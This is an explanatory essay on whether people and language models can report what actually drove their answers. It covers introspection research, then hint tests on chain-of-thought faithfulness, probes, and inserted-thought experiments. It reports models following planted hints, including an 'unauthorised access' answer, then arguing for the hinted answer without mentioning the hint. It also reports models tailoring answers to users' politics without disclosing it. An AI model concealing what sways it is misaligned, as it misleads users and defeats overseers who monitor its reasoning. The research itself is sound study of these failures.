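Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they usually work out a plausible cause rather than remember the actual one. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. Carruthers similarly holds that people know their own thoughts by interpretation.

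If this is right, people should also report plausible-sounding influences that had no effect. In one experiment, students watched a short film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant's intelligence, sympathy, flexibility and likeability, and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement.

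For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the actual effects, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the outsiders did just as well, at 0.98, because it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were near zero or negative (0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking), and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

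Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This test is useful, but their evidence that people fail it is weaker than it looks, because each correlation compares group averages for only five details. If the spilt coffee made one reader like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, both might report this correctly, but the averages would hide it. Critics who later reanalysed the data found signs that the readers knew something about their own reasons.

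### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that most of these failures came from asking people for information they had never had. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. People can say what is in it now, and what was in it earlier if that passed into long-term memory and they can find it again. If something was never in short-term memory, they can only infer it.

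Someone multiplying 17 by 45 using the school method might hold different things in short-term memory at different moments: the 7 they are multiplying by, the 3 they have to carry, the intermediate product 315 and the final answer, 765. They can say any of these aloud as it comes up, but they can't say how they knew that 7 × 5 is 35, because they recalled it from long-term memory without any steps in between.

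People can report fewer of their mental steps once they have practised a task, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon compare practising a skill to compiling a computer program, after which the program typically runs about ten times as fast but no longer stores its intermediate results where anyone can read them.

The model also has three levels of verbalization, or putting thinking into words, which differ in how much extra work the speaker has to do.

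| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says aloud what is already in words | "Four eighty" | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or other wordless content into words | "The small disc is on the left peg" | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
| 3 | Selects, explains or infers | "I rounded up because 20 is easier to multiply" | May take a different course |

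Thinking aloud stays at the first two levels. Explaining belongs to the third, because the speaker has to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Their reasons may have been accurate, but the thinking they described was better than it would have been if they had worked in silence.

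When people explain their reasoning afterwards, they have to remember what they were thinking, and may fill any gaps with inference. The wording of the question can also affect their answer. If an experimenter asks "Did you try to free the largest disc first?", the person might say yes whatever they did. Mentioning the largest disc without a prompt is much better evidence.

People thinking aloud also tend to fall silent when a task gets difficult, which is often when an observer most wants to hear from them. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol (a transcript of someone thinking aloud) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

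### How far the two sides disagree

Ericsson and Simon made several objections to the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review, including that experimenters had asked questions people could not answer from memory. They had asked some people why they took more electric shock than average, which nobody could know without seeing how others behaved. They had asked others how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing.

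They also objected that the questions mostly came too late, after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. That objection doesn't apply to the stocking study, because the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice. If shoppers never thought about the stockings' position, asking even sooner wouldn't have helped, because the position was never in short-term memory for them to report.

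Ericsson and Simon's rereading of Maier's experiment is more persuasive. The people who said the pendulum idea had come to them in a single step didn't mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. This suggests that those who mentioned the moving cord remembered it, and weren't guessing as Nisbett and Wilson suspected. But the rereading doesn't explain why everyone who saw the twirled weight before the moving cord credited the weight.

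The two sides partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often have to infer their reasons. A person who says "I got 315" is reporting something they had in mind. But "I chose these because of the knit" is a claim about cause and effect, and the person could have had the knit in mind without it affecting their choice.

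### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

The prediction that thinking aloud is harmless has held up well on average. A later meta-analysis covered 94 comparisons between people who spoke while they worked and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked in silence. All forms of reporting tended to slow people down.

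This makes it less likely that talking distorts the reasoning. It doesn't show that what people say is true, since someone could solve a puzzle as well as usual while describing their reasoning poorly. To check the description, researchers have to compare it with what people do.

Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people sorting cards stated the rule they were following each time, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating a rule may commit a person to following it, which weakens this evidence. In another study they cite, people described only afterwards how they had been choosing between patterns, and their descriptions fitted more than 90% of their choices. Later reports can therefore be accurate, at least when people have been following a simple rule that they had in mind.

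### When the answer comes suddenly

Even if the average effect is near zero, talking could still harm performance on some tasks. Insight problems are the most likely candidates, because people get stuck on them and then suddenly see the answer. In one well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

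In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) suggested that while a person is still pursuing wrong ideas, the right one may grow stronger in memory outside their awareness. Talking might then keep attention on the wrong ideas, because those are the ones the person can describe. They called this interference "verbal overshadowing".

In one experiment, students tried to solve six insight problems and were interrupted two minutes into each. Some spent the next 90 seconds writing down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. A second experiment with 123 students gave similar figures, 37% and 48%. Students in that experiment who worked without interruption solved 51%, which suggests that the writing hurt performance, not that the crossword helped.

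However, in the first experiment, more than half of the gap appeared before anyone wrote anything. In the first two minutes, the writers had solved 15% of the problems, compared with 22% for the crossword group. The writers knew from the start that they would have to report their strategies, so they may already have been describing them silently. The early gap wasn't statistically significant, so it may also have been due to chance differences between the groups.

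In a third experiment, students simply thought aloud as they worked. They again solved fewer insight problems than silent students, but did as well on ordinary ones. This result more directly challenges Ericsson and Simon, who expected that simply thinking aloud would slow people down but not reduce how many problems they solved.

Later results have been mixed. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reviews several of them. Fleck and Weisberg found that thinking aloud made no difference to how well people solved insight problems. Gilhooly and colleagues found that it hurt performance somewhat on spatial problems and helped somewhat on verbal ones, but its effect did not clearly differ between insight problems and others. In another experiment, people did better on insight problems when they repeated a string of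 numbers aloud, which makes it hard for people to talk themselves through a problem.

Some studies that found no overshadowing may have missed a real effect, since a result that isn't statistically significant can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier data with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, or the reverse. They found that some researchers had been wrong to conclude that there was no overshadowing.

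Macchi and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 students in Milan, using two problems. One was an insight problem in which students had to make a deer drawn with lines face another way by moving one of five lines. Of the students who worked in silence, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who talked as they worked. The other problem was a sum with letters in place of digits, and talking raised the success rate on it from 30% to 80%.

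The experiment used only one problem of each kind and 30 students in each group, so these figures may not apply to other problems. The students who talked also had to explain the procedure they were using, and the experimenter prompted them whenever they were silent for 15 seconds. This was probably Level 3 verbalization, which would account for the large improvement on the sum. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explaining hinders insight than that thinking aloud does. Talking probably hurts performance on some insight problems, but nobody has established which ones or by how much.

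When talking prevents someone from solving a problem, the transcript is a poor guide to how they would have solved it in silence. When they do solve it, the transcript may omit the decisive step. Both sides cite a 1937 study by Durkin, who had people think aloud while solving puzzles. Schooler and colleagues point out that her participants usually went quiet just before a sudden solution. Ericsson and Simon point out that Durkin could always trace the steps leading up to the solution in what participants had said earlier. Both points can be right, since a transcript may accurately show what someone tried and when the answer came, while their explanation of what prompted it, like the story about the monkeys, may be a guess.

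### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People can also give reasons for a decision they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on a few trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, an effect now known as choice blindness.

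Some participants mentioned details that appeared only in the photograph they hadn't chosen, such as earrings. The earrings can't have been why they chose the other woman, so this is clearly confabulation. The mistake is understandable, because they had no reason to suspect a trick. Once they accepted that this was the face they had picked, they looked at it and found something to like.

More worryingly, these explanations sounded much like the ones people gave for their real choices. If people made up the false explanations by looking at the photograph, they may have made up the others the same way. But people can sound equally sure whether they are remembering a reason or making one up, so the similarity shows only that listeners can't tell the two apart. People also had little at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces, and they might do better at explaining a decision they had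 spent weeks on.

Asking people to write down their reasons before they decide may change what they decide. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which people tasted strawberry jams. Those who simply rated the jams agreed quite well with expert tasters. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts very little, but their ratings closely matched their written reasons. The reasons had probably shaped the ratings. If so, writing the reasons first made them a more faithful record of the judgement, but also made the judgement less expert.

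The philosopher Sam Wilkinson and the psychologist Charles Fernyhough have argued that inner speech can also mislead the person who produces it. Someone might silently say "I don't mind that she got the promotion" and take this as proof that they don't mind, despite having been short with her all week. An exact transcript of their inner speech would then include a false statement about how they feel.

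### Which reports hold up

People's reports of their reasoning are most trustworthy for slow tasks in which each step uses the result of the last. Someone who says "480" and then "72" while working out the answer 408 is reporting what they have in mind, and an observer can check that 480 minus 72 is 408. The person can probably still give a good account a few seconds after finishing.

Their account is likely to be less accurate if they are asked, after fifty such sums, how they did them in general. Ericsson and Simon point out that people may then answer from what they know about how the task should be done. This is one way an honest person who rounded 17 up to 20 could end up describing the school method.

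Reports of causes deserve less trust, even when people give them immediately, but they aren't worthless. Someone hit by a stranger can correctly say why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible alternatives. These conditions may well hold for the committee member's objection about Mill Road, but they don't hold for a shopper's choice between identical stockings.

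Training can also make people more accurate about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave various factors when diagnosing patients or assessing shares. In almost all the studies, their answers bore some relation to the weights researchers calculated from their actual judgements, though there were serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were mostly remembering the rules they had learned.

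An expert's account of what decided a case can come from a textbook rather than self-knowledge and still be right, which is enough for someone who only wants to know what decided it. But such an account will be wrong whenever the expert departs from the textbook without noticing. To find out whether dislike of a defendant swayed a judge, it would be better to compare the judge's rulings in similar cases where defendants behaved differently in court than to ask the judge again.

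## Do language models leave out of their written reasoning what swayed their answers?

Maier had set the cord moving himself, so he knew that people had left it out of their explanations. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by planting a hint in a question. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which stockings a particular shopper would have chosen from a different arrangement, but researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and nothing carries over from one attempt to the other.

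### How the hint test works

Suppose a researcher has 200 questions with four options each.

1. The model answers every question without a hint.
2. The researcher picks an option the model didn't choose, adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and asks again.
3. The researcher keeps the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option. Say there are 50 of these. On another 10 questions the model switched to one of the two remaining options, and on 140 it kept its answer.
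4. In 15 of the 50 chains of thought, the model gives the professor's opinion as a reason. The score is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

Papers often call such a model "30% faithful". The score leaves out the 140 unchanged answers, so it doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model.

Some of the 50 switches may have nothing to do with the professor, because a model's answers vary a little between attempts. The 10 switches to the two unhinted options suggest about five chance switches per option. If five of the 50 also happened by chance, and the model didn't mention the professor in any of them, the corrected score is 15 out of 45, or 33%. This correction is less reliable when the hint is right, since a model that got a question wrong may well get it right on a second try without help.

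### From 25% to 90%

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes their experiments on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which came before reasoning models. In one experiment, they first showed the model some solved examples, with the options rearranged so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention them.

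Early in 2025, Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* applied the test to reasoning models. When the professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model described its influence 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic then used six kinds of hint and found lower rates, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioning the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. Some hints were more worrying than a professor's opinion, such as a message that said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. For the group of hints that included this message, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

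The chains of thought that omitted the hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. Training Claude to make more use of its chain of thought on hard maths and coding problems raised its faithfulness score at first, but the score levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In an example from Anthropic, a model is asked what increases cancer risk and given a hint that points to fish. It argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

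In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched their answers in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't acknowledge hints clearly more often than smaller ones.

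R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the company serving R1 may have updated it, and the judge was more lenient. The judge, usually another language model, reads each chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Young scored the same answers in two ways, which shows how much the scoring method matters. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the chain of thought whether the answer depended on the hint. The other searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

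| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second from bottom among the hints by one method and top by the other. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out", a search for "professor" counts the hint as mentioned, while Sonnet may classify it as having made no difference. A finding that models leave out one kind of hint more often than another may therefore depend on the method used.

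### What reaches the answer

Many users read only the answer that follows the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

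The models differed greatly in how often they used such words in the chain of thought but not in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, this happened in only about a fifth of cases.

Many of the answers that didn't mention the hint were a single letter. In its reasoning on an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash concluded that A was right, noted that the answer key listed C, and chose to follow the key. Its answer was only "C". That answer omits the hint, but it gives no reasons at all, so it can hardly mislead anyone about why the model chose C.

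Other answers gave reasons that could mislead. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, R1 wrote in its chain of thought that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported the correct option. Its answer then gave the hinted option, with an explanation about diluted urine that hadn't appeared in the chain of thought. A user who read only the answer would think R1 had chosen that option for a medical reason.

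The 11.8% is a rough figure. Young points out that a keyword search misses paraphrases, such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable", so some of these models may have acknowledged the hint. The search can also count acknowledgements that aren't there, because one of its terms for the hint about an earlier answer was "consistent", which could turn up in almost any argument.

### Hints that point to the right answer

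Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch. Their strongest hint was a supposed developer's note giving (A) as the correct answer. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where it was wrong (94.6%), but in only two of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

These percentages include every answer, whether or not the hint changed it, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, and the note moved it from a correct answer to (A) only 31 times. R1 mentioned the note in 30 of those cases. That would score 97% on the usual test, though 31 easy puzzles are a small sample.

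The difference between harmful and helpful notes may have a fairly innocent explanation. The model has a conflict to resolve only when the note contradicts what it has just worked out, and it resolves that conflict in writing. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model must still have chosen to ignore the helpful note, and that a faithful account would report this choice. That seems too demanding. A pupil who works out 408 and then sees 408 on a neighbour's paper leaves out nothing important by not mentioning the neighbour's answer.

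There is better evidence that the helpful note had an effect. Without a note, R1 double-checked its reasoning or looked for other solutions on 62% of the puzzles whose answer was (A). When the note confirmed that answer, R1 did so on only 45%. The steps R1 wrote down may still be what led it to the answer, but the note seems to have affected when it stopped checking. A reader who took the lack of checking to mean that the puzzle was easy would be misled.

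### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint may be lost when a large computation, with many values changing in parallel, is reduced to a sequence of words. They are right that an account that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

They add that the test can also pass false accounts, since a model might credit a hint that had no effect. People did this when they credited Maier's twirled weight with helping them solve the problem.

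To see whether models that omit a hint can mention it, they asked each question 128 times and kept the attempts in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They then calculated *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* such attempts mentions the hint. If *n* attempts switched and *c* of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance of choosing only attempts that don't mention it.

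Google's small Gemma 3 4B model reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts with the professor hint, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was an answer in the metadata or a black square marking the hinted option. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all three hints, most of all with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They argue that if models were faithful only occasionally by luck, the figures should rise similarly for every kind of hint.

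This is less convincing than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as the number of attempts grows. If a model switches its answer 50 times and mentions the professor in five of those chains, it scores 10% for one attempt and 87% for 16, even though 90% of the chains don't mention the professor. The flat results for the metadata and the black squares may mean only that the models almost never mentioned those hints.

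The judge is also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it by hand, only 36% of the chains of thought it had passed acknowledged the hint, and it had missed 69% of the chains that did acknowledge it. The more attempts such a judge checks, the more likely it is to pass at least one by mistake. The measure is still useful to someone who can ask a question repeatedly, since one mention of the hint is enough to alert them, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a single chain of thought.

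Their other experiment tests whether the text contributed to the hint's effect. It uses only chains of thought that don't mention the hint, and swaps them between the versions of the question with and without the hint. Suppose the model gives option C a 10% probability given the plain question and the chain it wrote for it. Adding the hint but keeping this chain raises the probability to 35%, so the hint's direct effect is 25 percentage points. Pairing the plain question with the chain the model wrote under the hint raises the probability from 10% to 50%, so the effect through the text is 40 points.

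With the professor hint, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two with the metadata hint and the smaller with the black squares. So the chain of thought was often more than a justification added after the model had settled on its answer.

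A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without fully explaining it. A model that has seen a professor's opinion in favour of C may write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument may make it more likely to choose C. The reasoning is then at least partly faithful, because the stated reasons contributed to the answer, but the reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion led the model to argue for C.

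Given this objection, Claude's 25% shows only that the other 75% of its accounts omitted something that had changed the answer, not that they were false. That is still a serious omission. The interference between similar multiplications that slows people down is hard for anyone to notice, but a model could mention the hint in four words, "the professor says C". Lack of room is unlikely to explain the omission, since even the model with the shortest chains of thought in Young's first study typically wrote more than 800 tokens.

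The difficulty of describing a vast computation also can't explain why a model would mention a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer, because the model had already put the hint into words.

Some accounts seem to be false as well as incomplete. The models that Chen and colleagues rewarded chose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, whichever answer it was. Their arguments may have helped them reach that answer, but the hint must have decided which answer they argued for. A model that presents the case for fish as its reason for choosing fish is giving a false account, and adding more detail about fish wouldn't correct it.

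### Newer models and harder hints

These hints all give the model an answer, so it can use them without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model would find it harder to hide its use of a hint it had to work out first, and supported this with tests on Google's Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help.

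A simple hint put a wrong answer in a label next to the question. A harder one gave a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

Every model sometimes followed the simple hint. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted wrong answer without acknowledging the hint on 38% more of the questions than chance would explain, while the excess for GPT-OSS-120B was 3%. When the hint was a formula, GPT-5.5's excess fell to 5%, and the excess for most other models was also close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the formulas, but almost always showed its working.

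GPT-5.5's 38% may be too high because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, and the summary could omit the original's mention of the hint. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge two possible causes of the drop with harder hints. The models may have been unable to work out the formula without writing it down, or they may have become less likely to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly.

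They also found that models often wrote out the working for hints they could have solved without it. The models didn't have to do this, so different training could remove the habit. Tests on successive versions of OLMo 3 suggest that training matters. After learning from example answers, OLMo often admitted the conflict, writing for instance "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". When it followed a hint, it failed to mention it about 43% of the time. After further training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, it followed hints less often, but it failed to mention the ones it followed 57% of the time. It also more often found an argument that led to the hinted answer.

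Outside exams, what sways a model is more likely to be its knowledge of the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's political views. Sometimes the model got a short summary of those views, and sometimes it had to infer them from emails or browsing history. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as it might when an assistant searches someone's inbox.

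Gema and colleagues measured how often models said so in their chain of thought when they adapted their answers to the user's views. All 15 models said so less often when they had to infer the views, and less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between the message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed how often they adapted without saying so, but it didn't reliably close the gap.

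Zaman and Srivastava's objection applies strongly to the individual scores here. A model that notes the user's politics and tailors its answer to them fails this test unless it also discloses the tailoring. But the strictness of the test can't explain the difference in scores between the user's message and the tool, because the information was worded identically in both. An assistant is therefore less likely to disclose that it is telling someone what they want to hear if it learned their views from their email than if it learned them from the question itself.

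## Is a language model's answer worked out in its written steps or before them?

Zaman and Srivastava's swaps suggested that written reasoning can help produce an answer, at least when a hint is involved. Given an ordinary question, a model that writes "20 × 24 = 480, 3 × 24 = 72, 480 − 72 = 408" may need each line to get to the next. It may also have computed 408 in its layers before writing anything, and written the lines only because worked answers usually look like that. The text would be the same in both cases, so to tell which happened, researchers have to alter the text or look inside the model.

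### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several of the tests that later studies build on in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a large model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model to answer without reasoning further. If the model gives the same answer with and without the text, the text probably didn't produce the answer.

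The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. This makes sense, because the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions without writing out any steps first, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also added mistakes to the model's written working. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the model relied more on its working than on the question.

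The researchers also tested two other explanations for how the text might help. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra tokens don't help just by giving the model more passes in which to calculate. The model also did about as well when another model reworded its reasoning, so the benefit probably doesn't come from a signal hidden in the exact phrasing.

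The cutting test shows that a model can answer without the text, but not that it ignored the text when it had it. Someone who knows 17 × 24 by heart may still work it out on paper, and may change their answer if the working disagrees. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful. The text can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it changed answers more than on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

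### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A more direct way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict the answer from the numbers in the model's layers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). At each point in the chain of thought, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when they stopped its reasoning there. They also asked another model to judge from the text so far whether the first had reached an answer.

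On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the beginning, long before a reader could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

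In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

Another of their examples suggests that text written after the probe becomes confident isn't always idle. R1 was answering a question about the programming language Python, and the probe had reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version. At step 38, R1 began writing about the newer version, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer. Checking an answer usually doesn't change it, but it is still real checking if it would correct a mistake. Some of R1's apparently idle text may be doing this.

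The text gives some sign of when the model is in doubt. In R1's MMLU responses, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in 4.5% of steps when the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point, and in 2.0% when it stayed above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments are genuine. But 2.0% is nearly half of 4.5%, so they are only modest evidence of uncertainty inside the model.

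### Useful text that misreports the timing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine smaller models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final stage to the numbers in an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce from them. At each step they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% inside the model and whether it had appeared in the text yet. The two checks agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

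Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps where the text continued but the probability inside the model hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated", but the term refers only to timing, and the steps' content may be true.

To test whether such steps affected the answer, Li and colleagues cut responses off at one of them and asked the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same responses off at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that much of the text could be removed without affecting the answer.

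However, writing a chain of thought improved accuracy most on the problems where the timing matched worst (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set). One model got 98.3% of a set of planning puzzles right, although the text and the internal signal agreed on only 33% of steps. The chain could improve accuracy despite this mismatch if the model worked out its answer in the first few lines and the rest added nothing. A reader would then think the model had reached its answer later than it did. The correlation depends heavily on those planning puzzles, so it may not hold for other kinds of problem.

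The 61.9% figure is also rougher than it looks. On a question with two possible answers, an undecided model could give the right one a probability above 30%, though Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds up to 50%. They also counted the text as reaching the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it, presumably even in a list of the options. The cutting and replacement tests don't depend on reading the text this way, and they are stronger evidence.

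### Can readers tell which steps matter?

Only some of a model's written steps may affect its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can pick out those steps in solutions to maths problems. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They classed a step as important if it changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points.

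It is hard to tell from reading a written step whether it affects the answer. In one geometry solution, the model suggested that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps read like routine self-checking. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

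Language models asked to judge which steps were important did better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

This test is a little unfair to readers, because it finds steps that change the likely answer, and a step can be necessary without doing that. If every attempt at 17 × 24 includes "20 × 24 = 480" in some form, writing that line hardly changes the chance of getting 408. The test would count the line as unimportant, but a reader could reasonably mark it as important because the subtraction depends on it.

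Du and colleagues draw another conclusion that has the same problem. When they switched on the "thinking mode" of a small Qwen3 model, the share of responses with a better than even chance of being correct at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They say that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But they calculated the chances by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning. An accountant asked for 17 × 24 is almost certain to get it right, but still has to work it out. The higher share shows that the model had become more reliable, but it could still have been working out the answers as it wrote.

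### Inserting a thought

Researchers can also add a reason the model never came up with. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests whose answers almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein. They then started the model's chain of thought with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, giving either a hateful reason ("I hate human") or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

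The experiment produced 45,000 lists, 15,000 of them without an inserted thought. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item on the list, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item on the list, hateful reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item on the list, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
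| Model admits the hateful reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model admits the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

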